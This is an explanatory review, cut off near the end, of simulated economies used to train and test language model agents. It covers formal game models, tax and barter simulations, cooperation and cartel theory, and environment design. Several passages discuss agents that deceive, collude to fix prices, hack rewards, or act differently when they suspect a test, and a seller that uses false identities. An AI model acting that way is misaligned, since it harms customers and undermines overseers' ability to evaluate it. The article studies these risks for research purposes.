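# Simulated economies as training and test environments for language model agents

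## What an economy simulation for language models consists of

A simulated economy is a computer program in which several agents work, own things, trade with one another and are subject to rules such as taxes. Economists have long built such programs, usually with agents that followed hand-written decision rules. In newer versions, the decisions come from a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes a continuation of a prompt. Researchers use these economies to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. They also observe whether models cooperate, collude or deceive when they have something to gain or lose.

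A *language model agent* is a language model that repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. The *environment* is the program that holds the state of the simulated world, accepts actions and returns observations and rewards. The number and types of agents vary between simulations. *SimCity* (2025) has households and firms with differing preferences and abilities, plus one central bank and one government. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers eleven types of household, firm, bank and government and runs up to 10,000 individuals. An experiment on promise-keeping may need only two agents.

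### The loop

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tax system. Each worker has a skill level, which is the income it earns per hour. At each step, the environment gives the model a text prompt with the worker's recent income, its taxes and a window of its history. The model replies with a short structured line giving the number of hours to work, between 0 and 100. The environment multiplies hours by skill, subtracts tax, shares the tax receipts equally among all workers, and puts the result into the next prompt.

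Suppose two workers have skills that earn them 10 and 30 coins an hour, both work 40 hours a week, and the tax is a flat 25%. They earn 400 and 1,200 coins and pay 100 and 300 in tax. Each gets back half of the 400 coins collected, so they end with 500 and 1,100. If the more skilled worker cuts its hours the next week, the poorer worker gets a smaller rebate without seeing why. This small case already contains most of what makes these simulations hard to learn in and hard to interpret.

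The *reward* is the score attached to each step, the number that training pushes an agent to increase. It need not be money. Karten and colleagues score a worker with income after tax $y$ and hours $n$ by

$$u = \frac{y^{1-\rho} - 1}{1-\rho} - k\,n^{m}.$$

The left-hand term rises with income, but each extra coin adds less than the last, at a rate set by $\rho$. The right-hand term is the penalty for working, where $k$ sets its size and $m$ sets how steeply it rises. The choice of reward partly determines the outcome, because an agent scored on coins alone would work all 100 hours, while one scored on $u$ may well stop earlier.

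### The same thing in symbols

The usual formal description is the *partially observable stochastic game*, sometimes called a partially observable Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by nine components. The table below gives the symbol and meaning of each, using two rival fruit stalls as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | With two fruit stalls |
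|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}$ | the agents | the two stall owners |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the possible states of the world | both stalls' cash, stock, costs and prices |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | set a price, order fruit, send a message |
| $\mathcal{O}_i$ | what agent $i$ may observe | its own books and the rival's posted price |
| $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ | the probability of next state $s'$ after joint action $a$ in state $s$ | how customers respond to the two prices |
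| $\mathcal{Z}(o \mid s', a)$ | the probability that the agents jointly observe $o$ | who sees which sales figures |
| $\mathcal{R}_i$ | agent $i$'s reward | the day's profit |
| $\gamma$ | the discount: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much | how much next month matters today |
| $b_0$ | the distribution over starting states | opening cash and stock |

An agent's *policy* $\pi_i$ is the rule that selects its next action based on the history $h_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, \ldots, o_i^t)$ of its own observations and actions. For a language model agent, the policy is the model together with its instructions, and the history is the record of past events that the prompt still contains. *SOM* (2026) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) also include past rewards in the history. This matters in practice because an agent that never sees its rewards has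 little information it can use to improve within a run.

Each agent tries to maximize its expected discounted total reward, $J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t\big]$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can raise its $J_i$ by changing only its own policy.

A single agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities over the hidden state, because that history contains everything it could know about the state. This summary is no longer enough when there is a second agent. To predict tomorrow's price, a stall owner with a rival has to guess what the rival has seen, and the rival's price depends on a similar guess about the owner. Garrido-Merchán points out that in general no finite summary is enough.

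He also shows that if every other agent keeps to a fixed policy, the remaining agent can treat them as part of its environment. It then faces an ordinary one-agent decision problem, whose best policy is its best response to the others. Once the others learn too, the transitions and rewards it experiences change between *episodes* (complete runs of the simulation). The convergence guarantees of single-agent methods then no longer hold, and training methods have to handle the changes.

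Economies add one more complication, because their rules can change from inside. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, accordingly write the state in four parts:

$$s_t = \big(x_t, \{z_t^i\}, \{b_t^i\}, \mathcal{I}_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ describes economy-wide conditions such as prices and employment, $z_t^i$ lists agent $i$'s cash, stock and contracts, $b_t^i$ represents its beliefs, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the rules in force. A law passed at time $t$ enters $\mathcal{I}_{t+1}$ and changes the effects of every later action. When the agents are language models, their beliefs are harder to record than their bank balances, because the environment has no direct access to a model's expectations and must rely on what the model writes.

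### Work, trade, talk and government

Work is a task that an agent is paid to complete. For example, an agent accepts a delivery job for 10 coins, and the environment credits the coins when the parcel arrives. Paying for work requires checking whether the job is done, which is simple for a parcel on a grid and much harder for a consulting report.

In a trade, one agent might offer two apples for a banana, and if another agrees, the goods change hands. Designers can have the environment swap both goods in a single step, which makes theft impossible, or they can require each agent to hand over its own goods. Then one agent has to go first, and the other can keep what it receives without giving anything in return.

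Social actions include messages, promises and reviews. An example from Garrido-Merchán shows how much a message can be worth, although he uses it to make a different point. A victim is behind one of two doors. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and each must enter a door. They jointly score 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. If they can't communicate, their best strategy is to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A planner who sees both signals averages 6, and the rescuers could match that by honestly sharing their signals. If splitting up scores −2 instead of −20, following their own signals already averages 5.36, so communication adds little.

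Buyers and sellers often have a reason to lie, unlike the rescuers, who share a score. A promise such as "I will deliver tomorrow" is only a message unless a rule enforces it, and a review is a message about a third party's past conduct. *Agent Bazaar* includes a marketplace where a deceptive seller can operate under several false identities, which undermines any reputation system that counts each identity as a separate trader.

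Governance covers taxes, votes and sanctions. In one version of Karten and colleagues' economy, workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the agent that sets the tax rates, and candidates write platforms to win their votes. A fine for breaking a delivery promise is a simpler example. A contract, reputation record, fine or vote that changes the consequences of actions in the simulated world is called an *institution*.

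### Training, adapting and observing

Papers in this field say that agents "learn" or "adapt" in an economy when they mean quite different things.

Training, in the strict sense, means that an algorithm uses the rewards to change the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. These changes remain after the model leaves the economy and may affect its behavior in unrelated tasks. The other agents it meets during training are its *training rivals*, which can be fixed models, scripted programs or copies of itself. Training against copies is called *self-play*.

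Agents can also change without any update to the model's weights, through a growing memory or rewritten instructions. Karten and colleagues run all their agents on one small released model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the environment adds the best-scoring past choices to later prompts. They call this "in-context reinforcement learning", a name that can be confusing because the learning is lost when the prompt is cleared. The method also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The tax-setting agent reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare with the full prompt, but 63.0% when the researchers removed the sentence telling it to settle on what had worked. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), the population changes. All agents share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts, fixed bids and wealth, and the mix of agents evolves from episode to episode.

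The remaining practice is plain observation, in which researchers put an *off-the-shelf model* (one used as released, without training in the environment under study) in charge of a shop or a household and record what it does. The record gives some information about the model's earlier training and the prompt, but it cannot show what the economy's incentives would produce over thousands of episodes. *Test awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that its situation is a test or simulation, is a particular worry here because the model may act differently when it believes the stakes are real. Observation is also harder to separate from adaptation in long runs, because a model that reads a year of its own accounts may change its behavior even if the researchers meant only to watch.

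### Four words that need care

Han and colleagues list manipulation and collusion among the risks that a simulated economy could reveal. To count instances of either, a researcher needs definitions that can be applied to a log of messages and trades.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. For example, suppose four agents have 10 coins each and a common fund that doubles whatever they pay in and splits it equally among them. Each coin paid in returns only half a coin to the payer, so each agent does better by keeping its money. If all keep their coins, each ends with 10. If all pay in everything, each ends with 20, but if only one keeps its coins, that agent ends with 25. A bad convention is a similar problem, but one of coordination. In a game that Garrido-Merchán describes, two agents share a score of 0 if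 both stick with an old practice, a large gain if both switch, and a loss if only one does. They can stay stuck at 0 indefinitely, but since neither profits at the other's expense, a believable message might be enough to get both to switch.

*Cooperation* means accepting a loss or passing up a gain in a way that makes the group better off. Paying into the fund is cooperation. Swapping an apple for a banana is not if both sides gain immediately, though handing over the apple first and trusting the other side to follow arguably is. Whether an act counts as cooperation also depends on who is in the group. Two stall owners who both avoid cutting prices cooperate with each other but leave their customers worse off.

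*Deception* is causing another agent to believe something false in order to gain by it. It can be hard to identify in bargaining. Suppose a seller who would accept 40 coins says "I can't go below 50". If the buyer takes this as a fact about the seller's costs and pays 50, the seller has deceived the buyer. If both sides treat such statements as opening moves and discount them, nobody has acquired a false belief, and the statement is closer to a threat than to a report. A seller who misreads its own accounts and quotes a wrong figure is mistaken rather than deceptive. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare the message with what the sender had observed and with how the receiver then acted.

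*Collusion* is the hardest of the four terms to define, and it helps to distinguish two senses. A *cartel-like outcome* is one in which prices or profits are near those of a monopoly, whatever the cause. *Enforced collusion* is a cartel-like outcome that lasts because rivals punish an agent that undercuts them.

A firm can keep prices high merely by matching its rival's price cuts. Suppose two stalls buy fruit at 6 coins and sell to 100 customers a day, who will pay up to 10 and go to the cheaper stall. When both charge 10, each earns 200 a day. If one cuts its price to 9, it takes every customer and earns 300. If the other matches the next day, both earn 150. The first stall gained 100 once but loses 50 on every day of matching, so by the third such day it has lost money overall. Matching doesn't clearly show collusion, though, because a stall that was simply competing would also lower its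 price once it sold nothing at 10. A clearer sign is a response that makes no sense as ordinary competition. If the rival drops to 6, it gives up the 150 it could have earned by matching, and if it later returns to 10, the sacrifice looks like punishment. Experimenters can check for this by forcing one agent to undercut and watching what the others do.

### Two economies of small networks

Two projects established the basic design before researchers began using language models as agents. Both trained small neural networks from scratch with reinforcement learning.

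*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that Salesforce Research built to design taxes. Four or ten agents in a grid world gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses that earn more coins. Agents differ in how much they earn per house. A planner, which is a neural network like the agents, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the environment divides the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and planner train together, so the problem each faces changes as the other learns.

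Agents with low building skill became gatherers who sold materials, and highly skilled ones bought materials and built, though no one had programmed this division of labour. High earners also learned to avoid tax by bunching their income in some years and moving more of it into low-rate brackets in others. Even so, with four agents, the learned taxes outperformed those from economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula by 8% on a welfare measure that gives low earners more weight and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

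The gap arises because Saez's formula relies on a single figure for how strongly income responds to tax and assumes that one person's response does not affect other people's incomes. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the earnings of gatherers far outside that bracket. In a one-step economy without such links, the learned taxes reproduced Saez's. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy, and Mi and colleagues object that gathering wood and stone is too far from real economic life for the learned policies to transfer.

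The AI Economist supplied money, a reward for holding it and a central order book that matched buyers with sellers. At DeepMind, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether trade would arise with far less built in, and reported the results in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Fruit Market, their simulated world, "apple farmers" harvest apples easily but get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana, and "banana farmers" are the reverse. There is no money. An agent can advertise one of eighteen offers, from three apples for one banana to the opposite, and the environment swaps the fruit when two agents with compatible offers come within range. Sixteen networks learned separately, each over roughly 800,000 episodes.

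The agents learned to specialise and trade, and prices mostly responded to changes in the supply of fruit as a textbook would predict. On a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a mixed one between them, prices depended on the borders. When agents could move freely, one apple traded for one banana everywhere. When walls blocked movement but not trade, the price was about three apples for two bananas on one side and the reverse on the other. When the walls were too thick to trade across, the price in the apple-rich region reached three apples for one banana. In some settings with local prices, some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

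When Johanson and colleagues removed the offers and let agents drop fruit or give it away instead, the agents almost stopped using those actions and trade never began. An agent rewarded for eating fruit has little reason to put it down in the hope that a neighbour will do the same. With an older learning algorithm, half of the sixteen agents never did better than standing still and starving. A later study, *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), did produce exchange through dropping and picking up, after adding a campfire that kept agents together long enough to discover it by chance.

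### What changed with language

Agents in Fruit Market cannot lie, because they can communicate only through offers, and the environment cancels any offer that an agent lacks the fruit to honour. Once agents can write text, they can promise fruit they do not have, and they can also write excuses, reviews and campaign platforms. Researchers can then look for deception in the sense defined above.

Free text also needs an interpreter. Fruit Market had 28 possible actions, each with a fixed effect. Karten and colleagues use a strict format that a program can parse. In Concordia, a toolkit for simulations with language models, agents describe in plain words what they want to do, and a "game master", borrowed from tabletop role-playing, decides what happens. This allows actions that no designer foresaw, but the game master's rulings may be less consistent than code. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025)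 mixes the two approaches. A language model writes messages about economic conditions, and a second model turns them into numbers that are added to each household's observation.

The more important change is in what the agents know at the start. The main obstacle for the small networks was discovering trade at all. A language model has already read many descriptions of barter, haggling, cartels and tax avoidance, so it does not face that obstacle, but its behavior is weaker evidence of what the incentives produce. The merchants in Fruit Market could only have come from the incentives of that world, whereas a language model that buys low and sells high may be following what it has read. To tell whether the incentives caused the behavior, researchers need a comparison, such as altered incentives or a different model.

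Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, compared three systems of government after adding voting to both the AI Economist and Concordia. The AI Economist's agents are networks trained to maximise a reward. Concordia's are language model agents that act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do. The reward-trained networks did the most house building relative to trading under a mixed system, in which agents vote and the government carries out the result. The language model agents built the most under the most collectivist system when the game master prioritised equality, and under the most libertarian system when it prioritised productivity. Dizaji presents the comparison as exploratory. The agents, the action format and the referee all differ between the two environments,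 so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the results to diverge.

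## The argument for training and testing models in economies

The case for putting language models into simulated economies depends on five claims: agents will soon trade in earnest, trade mixes shared and opposed interests, money provides a score that a program can calculate, rivals that learn keep changing the task, and researchers can rerun a simulation with one rule changed. Each claim could be false without making the others false, and so far they are supported more by argument than by experiment. Economic theory also predicts some of what self-interested agents would do in such a world, but less precisely than one might hope.

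### Agents that trade in earnest

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, forecasts that AI agents will form their own economic layer and make deals faster than people can supervise. The signs it cites are the spread of agents and new technical standards such as Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers communicate. In one of its examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user.

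Some researchers use "sandbox economy" to mean any set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. The name is a little misleading, because it covers real markets as well as test worlds. These economies can be designed or can arise as a by-product of people adopting agents. They also differ in *permeability*, which is how much events inside and outside affect each other.

| | Sealed off from the human economy | Open to the human economy |
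|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | a simulation for safe experiments | a market with its own agent currency, which people can exchange for ordinary money under supervision |
| **Spontaneous** | agents that deal mostly with one another because dealing with people is awkward | agents that buy and sell in existing markets |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, an agent economy will emerge spontaneously and be open. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers mostly attribute to automated trading. In an open agent economy, a similar crash could spread to people's savings and jobs. They suggest that agents meant for high-risk sectors may first have to pass through a sealed sandbox, and they recommend supervised pilots with a limited job, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district.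 Sealing a working economy is difficult, however, because no single company or government controls how open it is. A completely sealed economy would also be useless to the people outside it, but a test world can be sealed and still be useful for testing.

All this is a forecast. A communication standard shows that agents can talk to each other, but not that people will let them spend money unsupervised. If agents do enter existing markets, they will deal with human customers and suppliers under existing law. Simulated economies inhabited only by language models leave those people out, so the forecast also weakens the case for such simulations. The case for testing holds even if few agents are deployed, since a small number with access to real accounts could already do damage.

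### Shared and opposed interests

Suppose the first assistant's user would give up the accommodation for 60 coins and the second user would pay up to 90. Any price in between leaves both users better off, so the assistants share an interest in reaching a deal, but every extra coin for one user is a coin less for the other. Chess players have no such shared interest. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents writing software as a team have only a common goal. The planner, executor and reviewer do different jobs, but none has an aim of its own that it could pursue at the others' expense. Agents in a market have such aims, and they may also pursue them against the wishes of whoever runs the market.

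A game with two players and two moves could provide the same mixture with far less computation, but an economy also contains several kinds of dilemma at once, and they call for different behavior. In the common fund described earlier, every extra contribution helps the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* also describes dilemmas with a threshold, where a group needs a certain number of volunteers and further ones add nothing. If a job needs ten people and twenty turn up, ten have wasted their effort. An agent that had learned always to contribute would help the group in the common fund but waste resources in a dilemma with a threshold, and we could not tell which had happened from a single figure for the economy's total welfare.

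Lee and colleagues accept that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society becomes more complex, but they also criticize existing economic studies for being too small, often with only two agents and a fixed protocol, because some effects appear only among many agents. A simulation with two sellers, for example, cannot show how a false rumor spreads through a market. It is probably best to use simulations of both sizes, and to prefer small ones when the question doesn't involve many agents.

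### Money as a score

A program cannot reliably grade much useful work, but it can read an agent's bank balance and use that as the reward. *Learning to Sell* (2026) used a similar reward to train a model to negotiate with buyers over several products. The reward was based on the seller's surplus, roughly the price it obtained above its own cost. General-purpose models tended to accept a low price too early, which used up both an item and a buyer who might have paid more for something else. The trained model learned to find out what buyers would pay and to match products to them, although the reward did not directly measure matching. It had 30 billion weights and obtained more surplus than general-purpose models with over a trillion.

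Payments might also solve the problem of dividing credit among agents that produce something together. Suppose an assistant answers a user's question with the help of a second agent, which consulted a third. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market can pass credit back along this chain according to how useful each contribution was, without a central judge having to work out each agent's share.

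However, profit measures only part of what people want from a seller. A seller that talks a buyer into paying 90 coins instead of 60 gains 30 coins without creating anything. Profit is a good guide to everyone's benefit only under demanding conditions: buyers know what they are getting, sellers compete, and nobody outside the deal is harmed. The two fruit stalls, for example, earn most when they don't compete. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may collect a reward without doing the work it was meant to encourage, a problem known as *reward hacking*, and that markets don't reflect some human needs at all.

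Money also gives more weight to the wishes of people who have more of it. One proposed remedy, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give every user the same amount of agent currency and have agents bid for shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, no user would end up preferring another's purchases and leftover money to their own. But a more capable agent might still get more for the same money by bidding better.

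Designers can score other things besides profit. *Agent Bazaar* rates models on a combination of market stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. The designers then have to decide how to measure integrity and how to weigh it against profit, so the score loses some of the simplicity that made money attractive as a measure.

The objection that profit can reward bad conduct matters more for training than for testing. Training a model on profit pushes it toward whatever makes money, including deceit if deceit is profitable and goes unpunished. In a test, this conflict between profit and good conduct is useful, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest needs situations in which honesty would reduce its profit.

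### Rivals that keep learning

A model learns nothing more from a fixed set of exercises once it can solve them all. In a market with other learners, however, buyers soon learn to spot a seller's profitable trick. Han and colleagues base a development plan on this idea. They propose *economic world models*, simulators that compute an economy's next state from the decisions of the agents inside it. Developers would train agents in the simulator, replace its inhabitants with the improved agents, and then train again in what should be a more demanding and realistic economy.

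Han and colleagues propose training language models in simulated economies, where the models would learn pricing, trading, stock control and lending, with rewards for both short-term and long-term results. Developers would also test whether a trained model copes with changed economic conditions, stays within its constraints and performs well against strategic rivals. Han and colleagues report no training run of their own. Their example of learning from economic rewards is AlphaPortfolio, an earlier system that trains investment agents by reinforcement learning.

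They also surveyed the field and found that 737 of 7,836 candidate papers published between 1950 and April 2026 met their definition of an economic world model. Most recent growth has been in simulations whose agents follow fixed rules, adapt through an algorithm or use a language model to decide. Simulations in which agents permanently acquire new skills are much rarer, and those in which the rules evolve from within are rarer still. Almost none keep correcting themselves against new data from the real economy. Language models did most of the sorting and the researchers checked doubtful cases, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

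Rivals that learn keep a task changing, but the changes may not necessarily make it more useful. Agents may cycle through strategies, each beating the one before it but losing to an older one, or they may settle into habits that work only among themselves. Han and colleagues themselves warn that agents and their world can evolve together in ways that make sense inside the simulation but contradict real economic behavior. Many experiments avoid this by using rivals that don't learn. *Agent Bazaar*, for example, trains its agents against a fixed model and leaves open how they would fare against rivals that keep adapting. The task is then fixed for the learner, so the fourth claim no longer applies.

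Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, make the opposite objection. They think most simulations change far too little, because researchers define the tasks in advance, close off the world and measure success narrowly. In real societies, people renegotiate their values and form new coalitions, and institutions break down, but simulations seldom include any of this. A trading agent that does well under one set of contract rules might fail when somebody invents a new kind of contract. Chen and colleagues want agents that can create tasks, ways of communicating and institutions that no designer planned, and they treat unpredictability as a goal.

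Theirs is a position paper and does not test whether models trained in open-ended worlds cope better with change. The proposal also creates a problem for safety testing, because researchers who cannot say in advance what might happen will have trouble defining what counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues list evaluating unexpected behavior as an unsolved problem.

### Changing one rule at a time

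Unlike a government, a researcher with a simulator can run the same year twice, starting with the same agents and the same money, once with a fine for broken contracts and once without. To use such comparisons, Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn broad ideas such as autonomy into adjustable settings, for example how many kinds of action an agent may take or how often the platform audits it.

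When agents can learn, it is hard to decide what a simulation should hold fixed. If researchers introduce a fine but keep the agents' old behavior, they measure how agents respond without having learned about fines. To measure the lasting effect, they have to let the agents learn again under the new rule. Han and colleagues give a real-world parallel from online lending. Borrowers start using language models to write their loan applications, which changes what a lender can infer from the text. The lender then retrains its screening model, which changes what borrowers benefit from writing. A simulation that kept the old screening model would give the wrong estimate of any new policy's effect on this market.

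Retraining also introduces chance. Two runs under identical rules may end differently, so comparing one run with the fine to one without it gives only weak evidence of the fine's effect. Even with many runs of each, the comparison measures that effect only in the simulated economy, and the result may not hold in a real one.

### When cooperation pays

Economists had worked out what to expect from repeated dealings long before anyone could run these experiments. Their basic model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. $T$ is the "temptation" payoff for defecting while the other cooperates, $R$ is the reward when both cooperate, $P$ is the punishment when both defect, and $S$ is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In every prisoner's dilemma, $T > R > P > S$.

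With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and in a single round both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Repetition changes this because agents can respond to what happened before. Suppose both follow a permanent-punishment strategy, usually called *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a point in the next round is worth $\gamma$ points now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. An agent that keeps cooperating earns

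$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \cdots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that defects now earns $T$ once and $P$ in every round after that:

$$T + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P + \cdots = T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ gives $R \ge (1-\gamma)T + \gamma P$, and rearranging gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

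The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. With the numbers above, the condition is $\gamma \ge (5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, lasting cooperation is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. At $\gamma = 0.3$, they are worth about 4.3 and 5.4, so an agent does better to defect. The threat is believable because once both agents expect defection, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

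The same calculation shows when a cartel can last. For the two fruit stalls, keeping the price at 10 gives $R=200$ and undercutting gives $T=300$. If the stalls punish undercutting by selling at cost forever, $P=0$. The high price can then last if $\gamma$ is at least $(300-200)/(300-0)$, or one third. A setting that helps agents keep useful agreements may therefore also help them fix prices.

A simulation's ending can undermine cooperation if agents know when it will come. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round, neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly rational agents would never cooperate in this game. Telling agents that the economy will run for exactly 50 days can therefore affect whether they cooperate, even if the designer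 means it only as background.

### Why many outcomes remain possible

Cooperation can last when the condition holds, but it isn't guaranteed to begin. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at any value of $\gamma$, because an agent that expects the other to defect every time can do no better than to defect too.

There are also equilibria in between, and some are unfair. Suppose two agents both cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, while in even-numbered rounds the first defects and the second cooperates. The first averages 4 points per round and the second 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point per round the second would get if any departure from the pattern led to permanent defection. With $\gamma$ at 0.85 or above, neither agent gains by departing from the pattern. More generally, a group of results called the *folk theorem* shows that if agents are patient enough, almost any feasible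 pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

Which equilibrium arises may depend on what agents expect of each other. Suppose an agent believes that its rival either plays grim trigger or always defects, and must choose between the same two strategies. At $\gamma = 0.75$, grim trigger earns 12 against grim trigger and 3 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 8 and 4 against the same two opponents. Grim trigger is then the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival plays it too. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the chance has to exceed 50%. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the lowest value at which cooperation is an equilibrium, even a small doubt makes defection the better choice.

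Experiments with people fit this picture reasonably well. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it. But in the pair's earlier experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), people did not always cooperate more as they gained experience, even where cooperation was an equilibrium.

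The early rounds of training may matter a great deal. A model that starts out cooperative and meets similar rivals can learn that cooperation is rewarded, while one that meets mostly defectors may never see the benefit, even with the same payoffs and $\gamma$. Predicting whether a model will learn to cooperate therefore requires knowing about its earlier training and its training rivals, as well as the rules of the simulated economy.

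Self-play adds another complication because the rival is a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an old argument that one should cooperate with an exact copy even in a single round, since both will make the same choice and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Opponents reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still earns more whatever the copy does. With the payoffs above, an agent that accepts the argument would cooperate if it thought the chance of matching choices was above 5/7, or about 71%. If a model reasoned this way, its cooperation with copies would be weak evidence of how it treats strangers.

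### Hidden quality

The prisoner's dilemma has no goods in it, so it leaves out a problem that any market for goods may face, which is that sellers may know more than buyers about what they are selling. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can make a market collapse. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

Suppose each car is worth between 0 and 100 coins to its owner, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold, since the buyer always values it more. But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 60, only owners who value their cars at 60 or less will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to a buyer, who overpays by 15. If buyers offer 45 instead, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average value to a buyer drops to about 34. At any price $p$, the cars on offer are worth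 only $0.75p$ to a buyer on average, so buyers expect to lose money and trade stops, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

An honest owner can't fix this by saying that the car is good, because the owner of a lemon can say the same. Language model agents might depart from the prediction as sellers or as buyers. If sellers admit to faults even when they lose a sale by it, buyers can rely on what they say and good cars can fetch a good price. If buyers are gullible, trade also continues, but they pay too much for lemons, so a busy market doesn't prove that sellers are honest.

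Guarantees, inspections and reputation can all help. Reputation works through the repeated-game condition. Let $R$ be what a seller earns from an honest sale, $T$ what it earns by cheating, and $P$ what it earns per round once buyers know that it cheats. If an exposed seller can reopen under a new name and do almost as well as before, $P$ is close to $R$ and the required patience $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=2.9$, honesty is more profitable only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.95. This is why false identities help dishonest sellers so much in *Agent Bazaar*, whose training experiments test a version of the lemons problem.

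Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials as a defense. A marketplace would sign a record of a seller's completed transactions, and later buyers could check the signature. For some purposes, an agent's owner would also have to prove that they are a single, unique person. If marketplaces applied that check to sellers, a seller who had cheated would find it harder to return under a new identity, which would lower $P$ again.

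## How a simulated economy is built and how a model learns in it

In a simulated economy, a program computes the payoffs that the condition for lasting cooperation takes as given, so a small design decision can make undercutting a rival very profitable or pointless. One example is a market with five firms, a simplified version of the price-war market in *Agent Bazaar*. Each firm buys the same good for 1 coin a unit, resells it and pays 2 coins a day in overhead. Thirty buyers arrive each day, and each buys one unit from the cheapest firm. Firms tied for the lowest price share the buyers equally.

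### One simulated day

In the morning, the program writes each firm a prompt. It contains the firm's cash, its stock, the unit cost, its last few days of trading and some of the prices that rivals posted the day before. A firm doesn't see its rivals' cash. It also doesn't see their new prices, because all five firms choose at the same time.

The model replies with a price and a number of units to buy, in a fixed, machine-readable format. In Han and colleagues' proposed design, a validator then checks whether the action is feasible. For example, a firm with 5 coins cannot order 30 units. Designers can also limit the model to a few options. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), households answer "low", "medium" or "high" for work and for spending, and preset intervals turn the words into quantities. This leaves little room for formatting errors, but if applied to prices, it would rule out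 the small cuts that make up a price war.

Some replies don't follow any accepted format. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated 100 agents in a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, each choosing among 19 actions, such as starting a shift, buying food or setting a price. With one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, 24% of outputs were malformed at first. Allowing longer replies cut this to 6%, and further fixes cut it to under 1%. A fault in the software that served the model had also corrupted the names of 16–35% of its actions. An early trial with only three actions had shown no problem. The program discards malformed replies, so a model that looks passive may just be failing to format its replies correctly.

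In training, designers can penalize such errors. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on board and card games, with a reward of 0.05 for a valid action and a penalty of 10 for an invalid one, which also ended the game. It scaled the games so that the best possible result was worth 4, so the penalty for one formatting error was larger than the reward for any win.

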